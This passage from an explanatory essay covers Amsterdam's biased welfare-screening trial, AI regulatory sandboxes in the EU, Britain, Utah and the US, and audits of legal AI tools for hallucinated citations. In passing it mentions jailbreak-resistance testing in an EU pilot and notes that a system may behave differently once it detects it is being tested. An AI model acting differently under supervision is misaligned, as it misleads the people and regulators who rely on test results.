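One weakness of this method is that the city could have returned false numbers, though the reporters saw no sign of this and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. A more practical problem was that the city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same. But a city that wants outsiders to check a test should store the exact data and model version when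 it runs the test, while doing so is easy, because they may be impossible to recreate later.

### Why the results changed

Investigations increased because the model was trained on cases of which more than half deserved investigation, and was then applied to ordinary applications, of which far fewer did. If only 7% of applications deserved investigation, the model would still flag 27% of all applications at the error rates the first test found for Dutch applicants, because it would flag about a quarter of those that didn't deserve it. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for flagging was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

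A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias, which is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because its weights compensated for a pattern in old cases. If that pattern was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the weights would have pushed too many Dutch applicants over the threshold. This does not directly explain the gap between women and men, since the city did not correct for sex. But reweighting for one trait can shift errors on another, as it did for parents.

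The model may have learned its new bias from the caseworkers, whose bias had the same direction, although the original model learned from the same investigations and was biased in the opposite direction. The change might also be due to the labels. If the staff who decided whether flags were wrong during the trial were stricter or more lenient than the experts in the first test, the measured bias could have changed even if the model's behaviour had not.

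Some of the reversal may also be due to chance. Lighthouse Reports released its data, but its analysis doesn't include group sizes or a significance test for the trial. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, that would be 80 men and about 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out chance only if the model wrongly flagged a large share of applicants. Comparing eight groupings also makes it more likely that at least one gap is due to chance.

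### Whether the city was right to stop

One can see the outcome as a success. The city set two criteria, tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it met neither and ended the trial before the model harmed many more. The live trial also revealed problems that the test on old applications had missed. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". That is strong wording for a gap that might partly be chance, but the decision did not depend on the gap. The model led to more investigations and was no better at choosing them, so it would have failed even if it had treated every group alike.

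Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. At the same pace, a year would have brought in about 6,400 applications, enough to show that even the smaller gap in the example above was probably real. Caseworkers could have kept making the selection while the model scored the same applications in the background, which would also have provided the direct comparison that the trial may have lacked. But experts would have had to re-examine the model's flags, as they did in the first test, and the city estimated that it had already spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That was much less than the €2.4 million it had expected to save each year, but the trial gave little reason to expect those savings. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

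The Participation Council and de Zwart believed the project should never have begun. The council argued in its letter that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, so an algorithm that scores every applicant is disproportionate. But the model was looking for more than fraud, since honest mistakes can also lead to debt. Caseworkers also already screened every applicant, so the objection to screening everyone applies to them too. De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and no adjustment to the data can answer that objection. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

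The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) makes a similar point about such systems in general. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* argues that fairness measures can help diagnose a problem but should never be targets, and that bias audits draw attention away from whether a tool works and whether anyone should use it. Amsterdam did test whether its tool worked, but it gave less attention to whether anyone should use it. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development and in the month the trial was due to start, and IJmker felt that the council was being informed rather than asked.

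Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that ending the project was also a decision, because it returned the city to caseworkers whose bias it had measured itself. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. They are right that the model should be compared with caseworkers, but the comparison doesn't favour it. In the trial, Smart Check was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers and sent more people to investigators. Berkers and Chen's argument is a better reason to address the caseworkers' bias than to keep the software. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council says its members had always called the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed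 it several times.

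## What a regulatory sandbox is and what happens in one

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator agrees the conditions for testing in advance, follows the tests and can halt them. Amsterdam, by contrast, designed its own live trial and decided when to stop. The EU AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox, and Britain and Utah already run their own versions. The schemes differ in how much testing they involve and whether they relax any rules.

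### Four things called a sandbox

In supervised testing, a company tries out a product with a regulator overseeing it, and the law continues to apply. A waiver scheme suspends certain rules for a company for a limited time. A shared test facility lends developers computers, data or testing tools, and need not involve a regulator. Programmers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, where faulty software cannot reach other systems. This isolation protects those systems but does not affect whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

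One scheme can combine several of these. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, offering financial firms both supervised tests and temporary relief from some requirements. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. More than 70 jurisdictions had copied it by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025).

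Comparing sandboxes to drug trials makes them seem more rigorous than they are. A new drug normally has to go through trials before it can be sold, and the main trials compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Companies join sandboxes voluntarily, and most sandboxes have no comparison group.

### Entering an EU sandbox

If a small company has built the CV-ranking tool described earlier and is unsure whether its bias testing would satisfy the AI Act, it can apply to its national sandbox, but it doesn't have to. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the sandbox is also open to systems that are not high-risk.

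The European Commission has to issue detailed rules for all the sandboxes, and opened a draft for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, small firms take part for free and larger ones may have to cover costs, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. A system qualifies only if it is not yet on the market or is undergoing significant changes, so a company can't enter the existing version of a tool it already sells.

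Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues divided the sandbox process into 29 activities. Most follow a single project from the first enquiry until after it leaves, and the rest link the sandbox to other EU facilities.

| Phase | Activities | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 2 | A helpdesk answers questions and helps the company classify its system | Authority |
| Application | 2 | The company applies, and the authority selects participants | Authority, with experts if needed |
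| Preparation | 4 | They check the system's purpose, settle the plan and document the technology | Authority, company and experts |
| Review of safeguards | 6 | The authority inspects the company's procedures and documents and suggests improvements | Mostly the authority |
| Technical testing (optional) | 6 | They choose what to test, run the tests and interpret the results | Mostly outside experts and the company |
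| Exit | 2 | They prepare papers for any real-world trial and write the exit report | Authority and company |
| Afterwards | 2 | The authority shares its findings and follows the product onto the market | Authority, with reports from the company |

Technical testing is optional in this scheme because some companies want only legal advice. The German regulator's web page, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, likewise puts examining new and complex legal questions first and mentions real-world tests as a further possibility. A CV-screening tool could therefore spend months in a sandbox without anyone measuring how often it selects women, although Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues recommend technical testing for high-risk systems.

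The company and the authority must agree on a sandbox plan before work begins. The draft rules require the plan to set out objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. Since the tool processes applicants' personal data, the data protection authority must take part too.

In the mapping, the company also sets the test objectives together with the technical experts, and it may run the tests itself under their guidance. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, admit that this creates a conflict of interest, because a company can make an assessment look favourable by leaving tests out. They propose that the authority set a minimum list of tests, and that the report record which tests the company chose so that readers can see the gaps. The CV company, for example, might test for sex bias, where it expects to do well, and leave out disability bias.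 A minimum list would prevent this only if it included disability.

### Trying the tool on real applicants

Suppose the tool does well on old CVs, and an employer agrees to try it on real applications. Inside a sandbox, the company needs only one document for the trial, because the 2026 amendments merged the real-world testing plan into the sandbox plan. The trial counts as pre-market testing, so the company does not have to complete a conformity assessment first.

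Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out the protections for people in such trials. Applicants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can have their data deleted. Qualified people must oversee the trial, and the authority can inspect it unannounced. The trial can last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. The company must report serious incidents and either fix the problem at once or suspend the trial. Applicants must also be told how to ask the employer to reverse or disregard the tool's recommendation, according to *Article 61*.

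Consent protects applicants, but it makes bias harder to measure. People who fear discrimination have more reason to refuse, so those who agree may not resemble the people the tool will rank. Refusals also shrink the sample. If 150 men and 150 women out of an employer's 500 applicants agree, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a test on that group would find a statistically significant gap only about four times in ten. The company testing the tool would need applicants from several employers to get a useful answer.

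People must also be able to reverse or ignore the tool's output. That works fairly well for benefits, where an office can pay a wrongly refused claimant later. In recruitment, the job may have gone to somebody else by the time anyone notices the mistake. It would be safer for recruiters to judge every application themselves while the tool ranks the same applicants in the background. This arrangement would also have suited Amsterdam's trial.

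Police forces can run a trial without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

The company could also run the trial outside a sandbox. It would send its plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority did not reply within 30 days, the company could treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A trial on real job applicants could therefore begin before any official had read the plan. The 2026 amendments opened this route to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

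The rules for trials inside a sandbox are mostly the same as those outside, but *Article 76* allows the authority to lift the six-month time limit and the requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. A longer trial can be useful, because six months may bring in too few applicants. Lifting the protection requirement is harder to defend. The sandbox plan must still contain appropriate safeguards, but how well they protect a disabled applicant depends on what the authority negotiates.

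Inside a sandbox, public bodies and others building certain systems in the public interest may also reuse personal data collected for a different purpose. A benefits office could qualify, but the CV company could not, because recruitment is not among the permitted areas. The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people in the data, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. An office could train and test a model on old files, but could not investigate anyone as a result. A live trial like Amsterdam's, where a flag could lead to a home visit, would need a different legal basis.

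### Suspension, liability and fines

Suppose the company promised in its plan that women's selection rate would be at most 10% below men's, and the trial shows a gap of 14%. The law requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to fundamental rights, so the company might reweight its training data and test again. If no mitigation works, the authority can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act.

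Suspending the experiment does not ban the product. Because a CV tool needs no outside approval, the company could leave the sandbox, assess the tool itself and put it on sale. The authority would keep its ordinary enforcement powers and would know what to look for. But the Act tells authorities to use their discretion in sandboxes to support innovation, and a regulator that has spent months helping a company may find it awkward to act against its product.

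The company remains liable for any damage it causes. If an applicant is denied a job because of the tool's mistake, the applicant can sue for compensation under the ordinary liability rules, whether or not the company followed the plan. But Article 57, as reproduced by Prighter, bars authorities from fining the company under the AI Act if it kept to the plan and followed their guidance in good faith. The same applies to fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance.

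Protection from fines under the AI Act does little for a company still testing its tool, because most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only once a system is on the market or in use. Immunity could matter more under data protection law, which applies as soon as the company handles a real CV. If the data protection authority had approved how the company stored CVs and the arrangement turned out to be unlawful, the authority could not fine the company for following its advice. That seems fair to the company, but it also removes a penalty that might have made the company question bad advice.

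In their mapping, Buscemi and colleagues also mention temporary exemptions from duties such as documentation and logging. Article 57 contains no such exemptions, and Ahern lists the inability to relax legal rules as one reason companies may stay away. The EU scheme therefore offers supervised testing and protection from fines, but does not waive legal duties.

### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what the results were and what both sides learned. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account" and use them to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

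The company carries out the CV tool's conformity assessment itself, so no notified body will read the report. The company can include the report in its technical documentation as evidence and show it to an inspector later. But neither document is a declaration of conformity, and unlike following an official technical standard, taking part in a sandbox does not create a presumption that the tool complies. Ahern thinks this could make sandboxes unattractive, since a company might get more legal certainty from following a standard without meeting the regulator.

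It is still sensible that an exit report does not create a presumption of conformity. The report may describe a review of documents, a test on old data or a trial with 300 volunteers, and it covers the version of the tool that existed at the time. With such a presumption, a company could choose a narrow plan and leave with something close to a certificate. The report's value should depend on what it contains, and an inspector should first check whether anyone ran a bias test, on which groups and with how many people.

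Rejected applicants will often be unable to check any of this. An exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must write annual reports on their sandboxes, covering incidents and lessons learned, but they need to publish only abstracts.

### A pilot with an official exit report

The EU-funded project EUSAIR has been running pilots to prepare for the national sandboxes. In the pilot that Buscemi and colleagues describe, an Italian start-up brought an assistant built on a language model. The assistant helps organisations write data protection impact assessments through a conversation in English, French or Italian. The EUSAIR consortium played the part of the authority, and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology tested the system.

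The testers used two tests. StrongReject, a public benchmark, measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safety rules. The testers wrote the other test themselves to measure how well the assistant completed assessments with different underlying models and in different languages. In the first run of StrongReject, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks worked. The developers added safeguards, and resistance improved in the next run. Legal experts judged the remaining risk, and the technical report became an appendix to EUSAIR's official exit report.

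The pilot shows that testing in a sandbox can reveal a weakness and let developers fix it before a product is on the market. The paper gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the weakness was or how much of it remained. The developers knew which benchmark the testers were using, so part of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. A second set of attacks that the developers had never seen would have been a better check.

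The pilot also provides little evidence about high-stakes decisions. The assistant drafts documents and does not decide who gets a job or a benefit, and neither test measured bias between groups of people. No national authority had to choose between helping a company and stopping it. But technical, legal and subject experts did interpret the same results differently. Experts would probably disagree in the same way about a 14% gap between men and women, so the plan should state in advance who decides what counts as a failure.

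### How many EU sandboxes exist

Each European Union member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Member states may share a sandbox.

In August 2025, only Spain had a working sandbox. Five other EU countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) takes this count, which covers 26 of the 27 members, from the European Parliament's researchers. Some countries will have made progress since. Spain's sandbox has taken in 12 high-risk systems. If all 27 countries managed 12 a year, the EU would examine 324, too few for sandboxes to replace a general requirement to test.

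The amendments also allow the AI Office to open its own sandbox. It would cover AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as an assistant from the developer of a large language model. AI for courts is among the exceptions and stays with national authorities.

National differences could weaken the arrangement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that providers may choose the less strict ones. Participation must have the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a CV company could take its tool through an undemanding sandbox in one country and show the exit report to an inspector in another. Common rules would help, but Buscemi and colleagues still described the Commission's rules as a draft in 2026.

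### Britain's sandboxes for medicine and finance

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, started the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. It brings a few manufacturers together with regulators and health service experts to work out what evidence such products need. The pilot looked at how to detect false statements in model-generated text, how to explain a model's output to doctors and how to monitor a product after sale. A second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026. The Airlock mainly produces advice about regulation and does not license products, so it can succeed even if a product performs badly, provided the regulator learns why.

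The FCA began AI Live Testing in 2025 for financial firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system on customers. The first group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Firms discuss with the FCA and a technical partner how to test and monitor their systems, and the ordinary rules still apply. The FCA's separate Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data to firms at an earlier stage. A firm's use of this sandbox is not evidence that the FCA examined its product.

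Live testing suits credit and insurance because some problems appear only when real customers use a system. But a bank has to wait months or years to learn whether a loan goes bad, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A short trial can therefore compare approval rates between groups, but it can't show whether the tool is equally accurate for them.

### Utah's two schemes

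Utah goes further than the EU scheme or the FCA's AI Live Testing by relaxing rules. A 2024 law created a state office for AI policy that can sign agreements with companies, for instance to reduce penalties or give them time to fix a violation. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic could use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone.

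That is a sensible way to hand over a decision in steps, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare harms. Even if the doctors found no serious error among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% of patients. The state would need to keep checking a sample of renewals after the first 250.

The Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, runs the other scheme. Since 2020 its sandbox has let approved organisations offer legal services in ways the usual rules forbid, such as being owned by non-lawyers or using staff or software without a law licence. Most participants have not depended on AI, but the scheme is relevant here because the court's innovation office collects data on services and complaints, and has reported few complaints of harm relative to the number of services.

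Complaint data come closer to measuring harm than a list of lessons learned does, but they are incomplete. A tenant who follows wrong advice and loses a home may blame the landlord or the judge and never suspect the adviser. A low complaint rate also means little without the rate for ordinary lawyers, or for people who have no help. An independent expert could review a random sample of the advice, including cases where the client was satisfied.

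### The dispute over waivers in the United States

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to bring waivers to the federal level. A company could ask to have federal regulations that hold back its AI product waived or changed. The White House's science and technology office would run the scheme with the agencies responsible for the rules. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

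Cruz argues that regulators wrote many rules before modern AI existed, and that these rules keep useful products from Americans and help China catch up. The argument has some merit. A rule that requires a human signature on every form may protect nobody once software checks the form more reliably, and a limited waiver can show whether the rule is still needed. Applicants for a waiver would have to describe their product's risks and how they would reduce them.

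Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, argues that the bill uses innovation as a pretext and would create an unprecedented way to deregulate broadly at the federal level. The length of the waivers supports this reading. A company that operates under an exemption for ten years is no longer running an experiment, since a test of a CV tool could give a fairly clear answer within a year or two.

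The risk of a waiver depends on which rules it lifts. Waiving a filing requirement does applicants little harm, but waiving a duty to keep records of whom a tool rejects would remove the data needed to find out whether the tool discriminates. A waiver scheme could exclude rules on records, discrimination and compensation and still leave plenty to experiment with. The EU's choice to lift fines but keep liability is a better model, because people harmed in a test do not have to bear the cost.

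### The evidence on sandboxes

Ahern finds little empirical research on whether regulatory sandboxes work, although regulators have run them for a decade. The best results concern investment, with studies of financial technology finding that more venture capital flowed into the sector where a regulator had opened a sandbox. This suggests that investors value lower regulatory risk, but it doesn't show whether customers were better off. Regulators reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increased competition. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time to help a few firms, whereas an advice service can answer questions from many more.

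Regulators mostly publish how many firms took part in a sandbox, what they tested and what everyone learned. They seldom report how many people the sandbox protected from a wrong decision. That number is hard to obtain because nobody can observe what a tool would have done without the regulator's corrections.

Comparing sandbox products with others does not show whether the sandbox improved them, because companies choose whether to apply. Suppose one in twenty sandbox tools later turns out to discriminate, compared with one in five other tools. The sandbox may have improved the tools, or careful companies may have been more willing to let a regulator look at theirs. If the regulator prefers well-prepared applicants, that adds to the difference. A system may also behave differently under supervision than in everyday use, either because staff take more care or because the software responds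 to signs of a test.

A regulator with more suitable applicants than sandbox places could learn much more about the sandbox's effects by choosing among them at random. A year after launch, it could run the same bias test on the products of those admitted and those turned away. With a dozen places a year, this comparison would take several years and probably several countries. It would be simpler to publish how many systems failed their first test, how many of those the developers repaired, and how many went on sale anyway. The EU's annual reports must cover incidents and lessons learned, but Article 57 does not require any of these three numbers.

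## Auditing proprietary legal AI

A company that enters a sandbox lets a regulator examine its product. Without such an agreement, outsiders can test a commercial system only as far as the seller allows. Legal AI is often hard for them to test because companies keep their code secret, licences restrict testing, and checking the answers requires a lawyer.

### Scores and assistants

Some legal AI produces a number about a person or a piece of evidence. COMPAS, discussed earlier, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. DNA-matching software calculates how many times more likely a sample containing several people's DNA would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if they had not. An auditor can compare reoffending scores with later arrests and test DNA software on laboratory mixtures of known people's DNA.

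Legal AI assistants research the law and draft documents for lawyers and judges. They answer in paragraphs with citations, so an auditor has to read the cited rulings to check an answer. Errors can also harm people indirectly. For example, a tenant may lose a home because a lawyer relied on an overturned ruling cited by the assistant.

Under the EU AI Act, many of the systems that courts use are high-risk. Annex III covers AI intended for a court, or for someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It also covers law enforcement tools that estimate the risk of offending or evaluate the reliability of evidence. A reoffending score would therefore normally be high-risk. The evidence category probably covers DNA-matching software too, although a program that applies a fixed statistical formula may not count as AI.

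Most assistants sold to lawyers appear to fall outside the high-risk category, because a law firm is not a court and does not act for one. The same research tool could be high-risk in an edition for judges and exempt in an edition for law firms. This distinction makes some sense because the opponent and the judge can check what a lawyer files, while nobody routinely checks a judge's own research. But the opponent's check is weak if they have no lawyer or rely on the same tool.

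### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | The right to ask questions and read the answers | Error rates on the chosen questions, and differences between matched questions | Why the system fails, and how it handles questions nobody asked |
| Documents and data | Design records, training and test data, logs, version history | Doubtful labels, proxies, untested groups, and whether the company's tests resemble real use | Whether the software does what the documents describe |
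| Model internals | The source code and, for a language model, the weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Programming errors, undisclosed rules, and inputs that would make the system fail | How people use the outputs, and whether the training data were true |

A system's internals are most useful to an auditor when a person can read them. In a points-based score, an auditor can see how many points each answer gets. A language model has billions of weights, which an auditor cannot interpret without further analysis.

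A failure rate measured from outputs alone can easily be too low. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors in the text of a legal document from omissions. A reader can look up a cited case and find that it does not exist, but can find a controlling ruling that the assistant missed only by redoing the research. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a false statement and another 10 leave out the ruling that decides the question. A grader who checks only what the assistant wrote will report a failure rate of 20%, when the true rate is 30%.

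Audit results also depend on which questions the tester asks. An assistant might handle 49 US states well but confuse one state's old and new eviction rules. If a tester spreads 200 questions evenly across the country, about four will concern that state, and perhaps none will concern evictions. An auditor with the code and search logs can look for the fault directly, while one who sees only outputs must happen to ask a question that exposes it. A company can also correct the wrong answers a tester has published without fixing their cause, so the next test makes the product look better than it is.

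### Trade secrets in court

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him high-risk, and the judge referred to the rating when imposing a six-year prison sentence. Loomis appealed, arguing that a defendant cannot challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula its developer keeps secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in State v. Loomis (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

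The court barred judges from using the score to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the report containing the score to warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how much to discount the score. Similarly, Loomis could check the accuracy of inputs such as his past arrests, but could not find out how much they had affected the score.

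ProPublica tested for group bias without the secret formula, using defendants' scores that its reporters obtained through a public records request. Outsiders can therefore do this kind of audit if they can get the scores and the outcomes. A defendant who wants to contest a single score also needs the formula.

Some defendants have won access to source code. In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to give Kevin Johnson's lawyers the code of its DNA-matching program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Their expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which users would not necessarily have known. The laboratory defended its results. An auditor who saw only the outputs would probably have missed the dropped data, because the program still produced a plausible number.

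In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access for the defence's experts to the code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA-matching program. The company had offered an inspection under its own strict conditions. The court instead chose a protective order, which lets the experts read the code but forbids them to reveal it. This is a good compromise, although reviewing the code is still hard. The program has about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour, one person would need more than eight years to read it. The experts also need the design documents and test results to know where to look.

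Under European data protection law, a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding an explanation of an automated decision. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. When the customer asked for an explanation, the credit agency cited trade secrets. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had applied. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the agency thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs case by case the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.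 National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

This would have helped someone in Loomis's position more than a warning, because an independent body sees the information before anyone decides to withhold it. But the ruling concerns automated decisions under the general data protection rules, and criminal courts handle data under a separate EU law.

### The Stanford test of 2024 products

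An auditor can learn a good deal about an AI legal research assistant without seeing its code. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products from the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Each product searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The companies had advertised this design as a cure for hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

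The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned a particular place or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They preregistered the questions in March 2024, before the test, so that they could not later select the ones the products got wrong.

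The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the product refused to respond or gave no source, and accurate if it was correct and properly supported. Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed in 85% of cases.

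| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column changes the ranking because Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate mostly by not giving usable answers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more room for mistakes. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database.

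Many of the errors were hard to spot. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's product said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is legally impossible. Several times it stated the opposite of what a court had held. A lawyer who only checked that the cited case existed would have missed these mistakes.

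Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches its practice guides and not case law. As LawNext reported in June 2024, critics objected to the omission, and Thomson Reuters granted access soon after publication. The researchers ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research in late May and found that it had the highest hallucination rate of the three products tested. A seller that can refuse access can therefore keep its weakest product out of a test, whether or not that was Thomson Reuters' reason.

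The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and only the companies know what their customers usually ask, so 17% and 33% do not measure how often lawyers got false answers. With 202 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about five or six percentage points either way. But the companies had advertised their products as reliable on questions of this kind, so the test was a fair check of that claim and showed it was false.

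The products it covers are now old. It includes neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the CoCounsel product that Westlaw released that August, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. Newer tools still make the same kinds of mistakes. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although the cited cases were real. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants about temporary insanity in Missouri and getting cases that did not support the answer. These reports show that the errors occur, but not how often.

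### Newer tests

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw's survey tool and Lexis+ AI on a task that both companies advertise, comparing a rule across all fifty US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor had spent months compiling the answers. Westlaw's tool was correct 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored about 50%.

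The two products failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the existing provisions but also reported 596 that were not in the official answers, often by counting a related law as the one in question. The LexisNexis tool gave few false alarms but found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer who wants to know which states have a rule is probably worse off with a list that misses most of them than with one that includes too many, because the longer list at least shows where to check.

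A research system called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. They have an interest in that result, but it shows that the task was feasible. STARA took about 50 minutes to survey the states on one question, while vendors of the commercial tools promise a survey in minutes, so part of the gap may be due to the commercial tools trading accuracy for speed.

Tests of other products have had better results. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three smaller legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four systems answered 79% to 81% of 210 questions accurately. The lawyers, who could use ordinary databases but not generative AI, answered 71% accurately, though they did better than the systems in about a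 third of the question types, such as reconciling conflicting rulings. An assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time can therefore improve on current practice if people catch its errors as often as they catch a colleague's.

The tools that most lawyers use are missing from that comparison. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one big vendor took the test and then kept its results private. According to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*, the terms of a February 2025 Vals AI report on tasks such as summarising documents allowed every vendor to withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew after the report was written. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel stayed in and scored between 73% and 90% on four tasks.

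A right to withdraw inflates the published results. Suppose ten equally good products score differently on a test only because of luck. If the five with the lowest scores are withdrawn, the published average will overstate the products' quality.

The latest tests mostly cover general models, which anyone can use without a legal publisher's permission. In early 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* by John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer chatbots 60 cases on Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge, which may have made them sound more certain. Still, a user could not have relied on stated confidence to decide which answers to check. In November 2026, EconoTimes'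 *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported on a test of 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services.

### Obstacles to testing

LexisNexis's terms of use forbid automated queries, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste every question into the product by hand. This limits how many questions a tester can ask. Testers of GPT-4 could send their questions automatically.

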